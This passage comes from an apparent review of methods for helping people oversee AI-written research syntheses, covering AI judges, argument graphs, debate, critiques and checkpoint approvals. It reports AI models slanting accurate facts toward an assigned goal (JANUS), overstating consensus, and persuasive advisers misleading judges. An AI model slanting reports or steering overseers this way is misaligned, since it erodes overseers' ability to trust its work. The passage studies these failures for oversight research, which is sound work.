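| Passing mentions classed as substantial | 66 of 84 (79%) | 34 of 84 (40%) | 65 of 84 (77%) |
| Agreement with the human classification (kappa) | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Codex's quotations and page numbers were all correct, but its agreement with the human classification was barely better than chance. Its database listed 84 articles as discussing the plume in substance, when only 18 did. A review based on that database would make the topic look far better studied than it is, and a passing remark could count as much as a detailed investigation. Some of the disagreement may come from differing interpretations of the categories, since the line between a passing mention and a discussion is a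 matter of judgment, but a reader who trusted the database would still be misled.

In the next experiment, each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. The prompt told the tools not to turn repeated, unsupported claims into facts, or to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Two storm experts scored the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. All three tools claimed more agreement than the literature supports, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One of the ten themes was areas of agreement, which may have contributed to this. An overseer who asks an agent what researchers agree on should expect some exaggeration, even if the prompt forbids it.

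One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do. In the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The synthesis accurately repeated a common mistake, so the error is one of source quality, not inference. The experts recognised it because they knew the field.

Both experts rated every synthesis higher for truthfulness than for insight. The expert who had no part in the original plume review gave the three texts 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for truthfulness and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. Al Kalbani and colleagues blame this partly on their own prompt, which penalised unsupported statements but did not reward justified interpretation. Strict rules can therefore reduce bad inferences by discouraging all inference, which leaves the user with a list of findings instead of a synthesis. The two experts gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and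 ranked the tools differently, so their scores are a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

### Whether AI judges notice faulty reasoning

An overseer without time to follow every step might hand the job to an AI judge. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether two scoring methods can detect bad reasoning in well-written text. For each of ten complex questions, they made a sound report and an equally fluent one with faults such as circular arguments and unsupported claims.

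One method, RACE, from the DeepResearch Bench test, has a language model write criteria for a question and score the report against them. It scored the flawed reports only about 9% lower on average than the sound versions, and it rated several of them higher. The reasoning score that Ben Avraham and colleagues designed fell by about 40% for the flawed reports.

To produce this score, an AI agent first does its own research on the question. It then writes questions that probe the reasoning a good report would need, each with a plan for what to look for in the report and what to compare it with outside it. An evaluating agent carries out the plans and searches for more evidence where necessary. The RACE judge has no search tools, so it relies on the text and the model's existing knowledge.

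The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a drop of 9% could be large on a scale where most reports score alike. RACE sometimes preferred the flawed report, which is stronger evidence than the difference between the percentages. The researchers also planted the flaws themselves, so their method might do worse on the subtler mistakes that agents make unprompted. They did not report how often it penalises sound but unusual reasoning. Because the evaluator uses outside evidence, a low score could reflect a false fact instead of a bad inference, and an overseer would have to read the answers to the individual questions to tell which.

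In another experiment, the researchers paired 15 true claims with false ones and gave every claim a citation that supported it. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the score from a citation checker stayed the same, while a score based on independent searches fell steadily.

### Making the steps visible

Reasoning is easier to check if the review separates its inferences from its findings, which was the purpose of the labels in the Spanish plume study. In the falls review, "118 of the 500 people on the supplement in trial A fell" is a direct finding. "The trial A paper suggests that the supplement strengthens muscles" reports an interpretation. "The supplement reduces falls" is an inference from all six trials.

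Both experts found the labels unclear. The prompt did not define them, so Codex and Claude Code each wrote their own definition, and NotebookLM worked without one. For example, "Across the six trials, 24% of those on the supplement fell" is simple addition, but no single article contains the figure, so one tool might call it a finding and another an inference. A workable rule is to call a statement a finding only if a reader could confirm it by opening one source. Any other statement is an inference, however obvious it seems, and the review should list the statements it is based on.

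Labels show where the inferences are but not what each one depends on. To show this, an overseer can draw the argument as a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links are steps from one claim to another. *Plato's Cave* (Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for research papers. A language model divides the paper into at most 16 short passages, assigns each passage one of ten roles, such as evidence, method, assumption or conclusion, and records which passages depend on which. AI agents then search the web and score each passage on qualities such as credibility and the strength of its evidence. The system also gives each link a confidence score and reduces that score if the claim at the start of the link is untrustworthy, so a weak claim lowers confidence in everything that depends on it.

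The researchers tested the system on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that people had already labelled good, neutral or bad. Given one good paper and one bad one, it scored the good one higher about 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. They had tuned the system's settings on the same papers, so it would probably do worse on new ones. They did not compare it with a simpler method, such as asking a language model for a single mark, so the result doesn't show that drawing the graph helped. A typical paper took 65 minutes and cost about $0.15.

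Its link scores also depend partly on the quality of the claims at each end and on how many words those claims share, so they don't measure reasoning alone. "The supplement reduces falls in older people with a deficiency" and "the supplement reduces falls in older people" share seven of their ten distinct words. The link would get a high mark for overlap, although the step from the first claim to the second is the error in one version of the falls review. To judge inferential quality, a checker should score each link as if the claims leading into it were true.

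A person can draw a rough graph for a review's main conclusion by hand. For the falls review, the graph is just a short chain, shown here ending with a recommendation that an AI summary might add.

| Step | Claim that the step leads to | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the trials | Participants on the supplement fell less often (24% compared with 30%) | Are the trials independent, and does each count according to its size? |
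| Finding the cause | The supplement reduced falls among the participants | Could anything else explain the difference? |
| Widening the scope | The supplement reduces falls in people over 70 | Do the participants resemble people over 70 in general? |
| Giving advice | People over 70 should take the supplement | Do the benefits outweigh the harms and the cost? |

Informal logicians, notably Douglas Walton, have compiled standard "critical questions" like these for common types of argument, so the overseer doesn't have to work out from scratch what could be wrong with each step. Answering the questions still takes knowledge of the subject, but an overseer without it can ask a specialist a specific question, which is quicker than having the specialist review the whole report.

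In the version of the review where every participant had a deficiency, the first two steps are sound, but the generalization beyond the participants is not. The overseer can keep the claim that the supplement reduced falls among the participants and reject only the steps after it. A single low mark for reasoning would not have shown how much of the argument was sound.

The graph won't show swapped columns or a missing trial. The smell of fish makes the recorded falls themselves unreliable, so it is a flaw in the trials, though it can easily be mistaken for a flaw in the inference to a cause.

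Graphs can also hide whether several claims support a conclusion separately or only together. The six trials support the conclusion separately, so it could still hold without one of them. But the recommendation needs both that the supplement works and that it is safe. A system that always follows the weakest claim would let one bad trial discredit the whole review, and a system that always averages could recommend a supplement that works but is unsafe. *Plato's Cave* offers both rules and two compromises between them, but the right choice depends on the argument.

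### True statements that mislead

A review can lead readers to a false conclusion that it never states. Suppose the falls review opens by saying that nearly a third of people over 70 fall each year, then reports that the supplement cut falls by a fifth. Ten pages later, it mentions that every participant had a deficiency. Each sentence is true and none extends the result to all older people, but most readers will.

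*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, notes that logical checks are limited because a claim can be logically sound and still mislead people who infer more than its premises support. *RCMN* (2026), which classifies misleading messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. By that definition, the checker has to assess the conclusion readers will probably draw as well as the one on the page. A missing source is a fault of selection, but if all the relevant sources are there and their arrangement invites a bad inference, it makes sense to treat that as a fault of inferential quality.

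In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether language models arrange facts to suit a goal. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone must make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave each three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once in the role of an institution that wanted a particular decision. The researchers never instructed the models to mislead anyone.

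The models included about 99% of the facts with or without a goal, so a check that every important fact appears would have found almost nothing wrong. But with a goal, all 12 moved the favourable facts forward, and the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one in roughly 11 more of every 100 pairs. All 12 also described the facts in more favourable language, the way a salesman might call a cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". The effect was close to zero for most models in legal scenarios, and strongest in those about the media, the workplace and finance.

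The scenarios were artificial, and a small language model judged the wording, but the results suggest that an overseer should find out what the agent was asked to do. A request to "make the case for" the supplement gives the agent a goal, and its report may then be slanted even if it is accurate.

The right correction depends on why a conclusion is misleading. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, missing background was the most common problem, and adding a little of it was often enough. When a preview wrongly suggested a cause or exaggerated how representative something was, the correction often had to state the implied connection explicitly. The falls review could be corrected similarly by writing "in people with a deficiency" beside the main result and adding that nobody has tested the supplement in others.

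Human and AI readers also sometimes infer unstated links between separate facts. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models sets of true statements, chosen and arranged to suggest a rumour that none of the statements established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Most of the 14 were small or old, so the strongest current models may do better.

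Neither voting nor an AI judge solved the problem. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the type of model. An AI judge that was given the original statements and all five copies' reasoning accepted 58% to 70%. The five copies were all given the same statements, so their agreement was no more independent than that of six papers about the same participants. Telling two small models to reason step by step made the problem worse.

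A check for direct support worked better. Reports of delayed flights and stranded passengers make it plausible that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice of closure establishes it. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks for at least one statement that directly establishes the claim and warns if there is none. With the monitor, the share of claims judged correctly rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points across four models. Some of the gain may have come from a change in the answer format, because the models could answer "uncertain" only when they had the monitor, and that answer counted as correct when the claim was a rumour.

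The monitor would be too strict for most research reviews. It found direct support for only 39% of the true claims, partly because it doesn't combine statements, and a review's conclusion normally depends on several sources. No single trial establishes the result of the falls review, so the monitor would issue a warning even for the sound version. Hu and colleagues suggest extending it to list the premises a conclusion needs, trace each one to a source and check the steps in between, in effect drawing an argument graph. Until such a tool exists, an overseer can use the simpler check on claims that ought to have direct support, such as a statement that the supplement strengthens legs. If one source shows that the supplement raises a vitamin level and another links the vitamin to strength, but no source measured leg strength in people who took the supplement, the claim is the review's own inference.

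## Experiments on helping human overseers

A person may know which checks to make and still make them badly, even with AI assistance. In experiments, researchers have given people an AI system's verdict and reasons, the evidence alone, another system's criticisms, or a debate between two systems. Most of these experiments tested whether people could spot false facts or misreported sources, and very few tested whether they could spot a bad inference.

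### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

DeepFact, the project on checking claims in deep research reports, includes an experiment that resembles an overseer's task. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three deep research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The main test covers 15 reports, which implies only about five students.

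The specialists checked about 40 claims from each report rather than the whole report. The researchers picked these claims, favouring ones that were important to the report or that an AI checker had doubted. They hid 143 test claims with known answers among them. Of these, 120 were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false, and 23 were narrow, true statements with sound citations. The specialists knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

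Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes came from rejecting true claims, so they missed at least 33 planted errors.

The specialists then did three rounds of a procedure called *audit-then-score*. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims and gave its verdicts with reasons and evidence. Where the agent disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the two sets of reasons and decided which was stronger. The researchers used a better agent in each round but didn't tell the specialists how good it was. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

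Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of decisions on the test claims. Its totals match the first audit, which used the weakest agent.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
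| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

Specialists accepted the agent's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the agent was right. The agent misled them in only four of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong. The agent's verdicts were right 73% of the time, so the specialist and the agent together did better than either alone. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because the procedure sends only disagreements to the specialist. Such errors go unnoticed until a better agent gives a different verdict.

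The first audit raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and took about a third as long as the specialists' first, unaided pass (21.1% of their total time, compared with 65.5%). Huang and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to estimate the final accuracy if the specialists had audited only a random share of the disagreements in every round. They estimated 89.5% for auditing three-quarters of the disagreements and 76.2% for auditing a quarter.

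Adding a second checker may help less than an overseer would expect. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second checkers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first checker. This made the two agree more often without making them more accurate.

### What a control group might have shown

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is hard to interpret because 84% of the test claims were unsupported. A person who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored higher than the specialists did after the first audit. Only 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered were unsupported. The specialists may have improved partly because they grew more suspicious as agents kept raising objections.

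Suspicion alone can't explain the final score, but the score doesn't show how many true claims the specialists rejected. They got 13 test claims wrong in the end. If all 13 were planted errors, they accepted every true claim and caught 89% of the false ones. If all 13 were true claims, they caught every error but accepted only 10 of the 23 true claims, or 43%. In a report where 27% of the claims were false, and no harder to spot than the planted ones, their accuracy would be

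0.73 × 1.00 + 0.27 × 0.89 = 97%

in the first case and

0.73 × 0.43 + 0.27 × 1.00 = 59%

in the second. Accepting every claim without reading it would score 73%. The same result on the test claims could therefore come from excellent checkers or from checkers who would do more harm than good on an ordinary report.

The experiment also had no control group that rechecked the same claims for the same extra hours without AI help, which would have shown how much the agents contributed. The specialists returned to the same material several times, and some might have found their own mistakes with the extra time. The breakdown of decisions can't show whether they would have, because no specialist went from wrong to right on a test claim unless the agent had disagreed with them.

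Another useful control would have been to tell specialists which claims an agent disputed without showing them its verdict or reasons. If they had caught just as many errors, the agent would have helped mainly by directing their attention. Huang and colleagues also tested AI systems in the specialists' role. In every pairing, having one agent audit another produced more accurate results than the audited agent did alone. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from comparing two sets of evidence, whether a person or an AI system compares them.

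The agents were also not trying to get false claims approved. An agent with that aim could choose evidence and write reasons that made a false claim more convincing. The low rate at which the agent misled specialists is therefore weak evidence about how specialists would handle deception.

DeepFact mainly tests whether specialists can catch factual errors and unfaithful citations, since a reader could expose many of the planted errors by comparing the sentence with its source. It shows little about whether specialists can find a missing trial or notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from accurately reported findings.

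### Evidence or an explanation

An AI assistant can show the overseer the relevant evidence, or it can interpret that evidence and recommend an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these two approaches with 162 members of the public. Participants judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. An AI system had supposedly extracted the answers from three short articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong by asking a model for plausible but incorrect ones.

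One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search. The last group saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The final two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
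| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different errors. People with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers but caught only about half as many of the wrong ones as people with paragraphs did. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the help works for an overseer whose job is to find errors. It would be an even worse measure for a report with fewer errors, because an overseer who accepted everything would score higher.

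People who saw the explanations put more trust in the AI system that had produced the answers, but they didn't report trusting the explanations more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise a reader's opinion of the original report without the reader noticing its influence.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it. More balanced explanations might have misled fewer people. The participants were also not specialists, and the articles were much easier than research papers.

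Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reached a similar conclusion about checking facts in AI-written text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they found that an AI assistant made human raters more accurate. But raters relied too much on the AI when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. They also got better results by combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence than by using either alone.

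*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends building on this approach and suggests asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. DeepFact's specialists did this, which may be one reason the agent seldom misled them. Its authors warn that assistance can do harm if it leads people to reproduce the model's errors, because human approval is then no longer an independent check.

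Evidence displays are particularly useful for checking citation fidelity. In the version of the falls review with swapped columns, a program could put each trial's results table beside the sentence that reports it, and the overseer would see the mistake at once. The displays help less with other errors. In a separate analysis of answers that combined several points from an article, Irons and colleagues found that people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They also scored somewhat higher than people given paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. A faulty inference may depend on several papers, and no retrieved passage can reveal that a relevant trial is missing.

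### AI critiques

Another way to help overseers is to give them a list of possible flaws. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had language models write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues extended the idea to code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critiques helped people in both settings, but that the critics also invented problems. The work on summaries mostly concerns how a text represents its source, and the work on code concerns whether a program is correct, so neither directly tests how people judge the inferences in a literature review.

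Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote text that was harder to criticise. An overseer therefore can't assume that critics will improve as fast as the systems they check.

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps an overseer, using weaker AI models in place of humans. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another argued for or against the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In these, the judge approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results.

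In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also stopped checking the work themselves once a critic was involved, and treated its objection as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at the task and whether the judge will check what it says. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but both questions make sense for a human overseer too.

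AI critics may fail the first test when they judge research quality. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The 95% confidence interval for the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so it may have done hardly better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the experiment in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

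TASTE collects only one overall preference, so it doesn't show whether the models misjudged the proposals' facts, reasoning or likely importance. A model that is bad at choosing proposals could still be good at finding a misquoted trial. The result is a reason to ask critics for specific objections that the overseer can check, and to give little weight to their overall opinion of the research.

### Debate

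In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the theory that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time. Two experiments measured people's accuracy before and after each kind of help.

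| Experiment | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 claims, 2025 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Covid-19 claims, 2025 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology claims, 2026 | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology claims, 2026 | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The Covid-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The 68 participants, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical, judged claims, for example that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The AI systems had access to relevant sources and cited them, and participants could question them between rounds. Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points.

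In the sessions with a single adviser, participants who began with the right answer ended with it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. DeepFact's specialists kept their right answers against a mistaken agent 83% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the specialists knew their subject and the DeepFact agent was not instructed to persuade them. But participants in both experiments recorded their own view first, so an initial judgment is not enough to protect people from an adviser who is trying to persuade them.

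Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the larger experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It involved 507 people in five conditions and covered little-known subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers selected participants so that roughly half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. In four conditions, each person read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a more specific claim. In the fifth, a single copy argued for one answer.

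The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This gain of 16 points is statistically significant, but the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. When people are unsure and guess again, their accuracy will tend to move back towards 50% whatever they read. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the single-adviser group, with an interval for the difference of roughly −6 to +24 points. The experiment supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests.

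Carro and colleagues got the best results by later combining individual answers as if small groups had voted, giving more weight to confident members. Accuracy calculated this way rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, discussion did not help, as people were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. This fits the earlier evidence from intelligence analysis that several people should grade a report independently. After a debate, more confident answers were also more likely to be right. Across two conditions, accuracy was 61.3% for all answers and 75.0% for the 27.6% of answers in which people were most confident.

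Both experiments tested factual claims. Neither gave people a synthesis and asked whether its conclusion followed from the findings in it.

Debate seems most useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which only the debaters could read a passage. Debate beat a single adviser in those experiments, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Much of the benefit may therefore come from debaters finding the relevant evidence, which could help an overseer who hasn't read a review's sources. In the version of the falls review where every participant had a deficiency, an opposing debater would have a strong reason to quote that fact from page ten. The overseer would still have to decide whether it undermines the conclusion.

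### Reducing a dispute to one checkable point

A debate can leave the overseer with two long arguments and no way to choose between them. One alternative is to have the AI systems look for the *crux*, the single point on which their disagreement depends. Suppose one system says that the supplement prevents falls in people over 70 and another says that it doesn't. If they agree on the results of the six trials, the crux may be whether any trial enrolled people without a deficiency, which the overseer can look up in a few minutes.

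*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this with AI models as judges. It used difficult exam questions, mostly scientific, on which two advanced models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer. In the other condition, the models looked together for the crux of their disagreement and could change their answers. A weaker model then chose the final answer.

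| Help for the weaker model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

Looking for the crux beat debate by 13 points, but beat reading both models' independent arguments by only five. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where one test recorded it. The score of 62.1% therefore mostly reflects how often the two models agreed on the right answer. A judge who always sided with the stronger model would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, although an overseer may not know in advance which model is stronger.

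This makes the experiment a weak test of whether a crux helps someone check an argument. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it also depends on honest advisers. Two models can agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement may look more convincing than a dispute would. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than the joint search.

The exam questions tested both scientific knowledge and reasoning, so they came closer to testing inferential quality than the Covid-19 claims did. But each question had a fixed set of answers, and the models did not have to weigh a body of studies. The results also can't substitute for results from human judges, because Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's accuracy but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

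An overseer who doesn't trust the AI to choose which point to check can choose one at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference timetable with *J* requirements, such as a free room for each speaker. If the timetable breaks at least one requirement, checking one at random will find a violation with a probability of at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the AI is. This guarantee depends on the person checking correctly and having a complete list of requirements, which a literature review rarely provides. An overseer can sample a review's citations at random but can't sample the studies it left out.

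### Whether people use the chance to check

This help is wasted if the overseer approves the report without using it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with CoSLR, an AI system for writing systematic literature reviews. CoSLR stops at several points and won't continue until the user approves its work. The user must accept the search strategy, choose the papers and validate the final report.

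After using the system for about 15 minutes, 63 students, researchers and software professionals rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a five-point scale, 22 of them (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Islam and colleagues interpret ratings of 4 or 5 as willingness to accept the output unchecked.

With so few participants, the true share could be between about 23% and 47%. The figure also measures only the trust people reported, since nobody observed whether they would have skipped the checks. Someone who rated a system highly after a short demonstration might still open the sources before publishing under their own name, and someone who gave a low rating might click through the approvals when a deadline was near. Researchers chose 4 or 5 less often than the other participants (30% compared with 43.5%), but the difference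 was too small to be reliable in a sample of this size.

The people who trusted the output more also expected the system to save them more time, though the link was weak. None of them had completed a full review, so their estimates probably reflected their attitudes towards AI as much as the time the system would save. Even so, when an organisation buys such a system, its most enthusiastic users may also be the least inclined to check its output.

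Islam and colleagues suggest making some approvals harder to give. The user might have to open a cited source or check a particular claim against the evidence instead of just clicking a button. They would reserve these checks for stages where an error does the most damage, such as choosing studies and writing the final synthesis. Earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduce overreliance, but that people consider systems with them less useful. Asking users how much they like a system is therefore a poor way to tell whether it helps them catch errors.

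### Separate checks and one overall judgment

None of these experiments had one group judge a synthesis's sources and reasoning separately while another group gave the same synthesis a single mark. They therefore can't show directly whether judging them separately leads to better decisions.

The closest evidence comes from experiments that divided an argument into steps. Zhang and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which William Saunders and others gave each judge only one step. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. These results are a reason not to split a review too finely. Their implications are less clear for an overseer who reads the whole review and then judges its sources and reasoning in turn, because that person can still see how the steps fit together.

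Separate checks also create more opportunities to reject good work. Suppose that an overseer makes four independent checks, and that each one correctly passes a sound review 90% of the time. The chance that a sound review passes all four is

0.9⁴ = 66%,

so the overseer would raise a false alarm about a third of sound reviews. A single overall judgment has only one chance to go wrong in this way, though it may also miss more errors. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing the work can still pay off if each smaller check is enough easier than the whole that people make fewer mistakes. Their argument is mathematical, and their simulations used only AI models, so it remains to be measured how much easier the separate checks are for people.

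A direct test could use sound versions of a review alongside versions with weak sources, a missing study, misreported findings or a faulty inference. DeepFact shows that researchers can plant errors in real reports without an expert having to check every sentence, and DREAM has already tested AI judges on fluent reports written to contain flawed reasoning. People would spend the same amount of time on each review, using either a four-part form or a single scale, and then decide whether to rely on its conclusion. Without the sound versions, the group that rejected the most reviews would appear to be the best at judging them.

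## Combining the separate judgments into a verdict

An overseer who has judged a review's sources, selection, citations and reasoning still has to decide whether to rely on its conclusion. The overseer can use a small probability model to combine these judgments and see which one deserves more work.

### One finding from one source

Suppose a review's conclusion depends on a single trial, which found that the supplement reduced falls among its participants. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a model for such cases in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). It uses three probabilities:

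- *p*, that the finding is true, judged without the trial
- *r*, that the trial is reliable, in which case it reports the truth
- *a*, that an unreliable trial would report this finding anyway, whether or not it is true.

In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) treat this as the least a reader can assume about an unfamiliar source, not as a description of how real sources behave.

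If the finding is true, a reliable trial will report it, and an unreliable one may report it by luck. The total probability of the report is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the finding is false, only an unreliable trial will report it, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the finding is true, given the report, is

*p*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / [*p*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*a*].

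With *p* = 0.3, *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79.

The overseer then applies the judgment of inferential quality. Suppose the review concludes that the supplement reduces falls in all people over 70. The overseer gives this conclusion a probability of 0.9 if the finding is true and 0.2 if it is false. The finding has a probability of 0.79, so the conclusion's probability is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.75.

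Citation fidelity matters because the overseer has read only the review's account of the trial. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence analysis, multiplies the reliabilities of successive links in a chain of reports. If there is a 90% chance that the review copied the result correctly, *r* falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the conclusion to 0.71. This assumes that a miscopied result is as uninformative as an unreliable trial. Confirming the figures in the trial itself removes the discount.

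A failure of selection can do much more damage. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) gives the formula for combining reports from sources that have nothing in common except the truth they report on. With the numbers above, each favourable report multiplies the odds of the finding by nine and each contrary report divides them by nine. So if the review missed one contrary trial of the same quality, the probability of the finding drops back to 0.3 and that of the conclusion to 0.41.

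The value of *a* depends on who ran and published the trial. If a company that sells the supplement paid for a badly run trial, the trial might well report a benefit whether or not the supplement works. Raising *a* to 0.9 lowers the finding from 0.79 to 0.70.

To turn a probability into a decision, the overseer has to compare the harm each possible mistake would do. If relying on a false conclusion would do four times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the overseer should rely on the conclusion only if its probability is above 0.8. Its probability is 0.76, just below that threshold. A closer look at the trial's methods might raise *r* to 0.95, which would raise the conclusion's probability to 0.86. But if the inference were weaker, so that the conclusion had a probability of only 0.75 even if the finding were true, checking the source could not raise it above 0.8. The overseer should then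 work on the inference instead, which a single mark for the whole review would not show.

*From Unreliable Sources* makes a related criticism of the Admiralty Code, which has no rule for combining its two grades. In the essay's terms, the information grade is the probability before the report, much like *p*, and the source grade determines how far the report should change it.

### How a report changes belief in its source

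The same report that makes the finding more believable makes the trial less so. The probability that the trial is reliable, given its report, is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)*a*),

which is 0.24 / 0.34, or about 0.71, down from 0.8. The overseer thought the finding unlikely, and unlikely findings come disproportionately from unreliable trials. In this model, a report lowers trust in its source whenever *p* is smaller than *a*, and raises it whenever *p* is larger.

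People reason in roughly this way without instruction. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants plausible and implausible claims from better and worse sources, such as a nurse's recommendation of valium for a severe cough. Participants lost trust in sources that made unexpected claims and gave more weight to claims from sources they trusted.

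The overseer's judgments of the source and the finding are therefore no longer independent once the report is in. There is now a 71% chance that the trial is reliable and the finding true, a 9% chance that the trial is unreliable but happened to be right, and a 21% chance that it is unreliable and wrong (figures are rounded). Multiplying the separate probabilities that the finding is true (79%) and that the trial is reliable (71%) would put the chance of both at only 56%.

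A more likely mistake is to count the result's implausibility twice. An overseer who finds the result hard to believe might mark the trial down to 0.71 and then also apply the low starting probability of 0.3, which gives 0.71 for the finding instead of 0.79. The overseer can avoid this by rating the trial's methods before reading its result.

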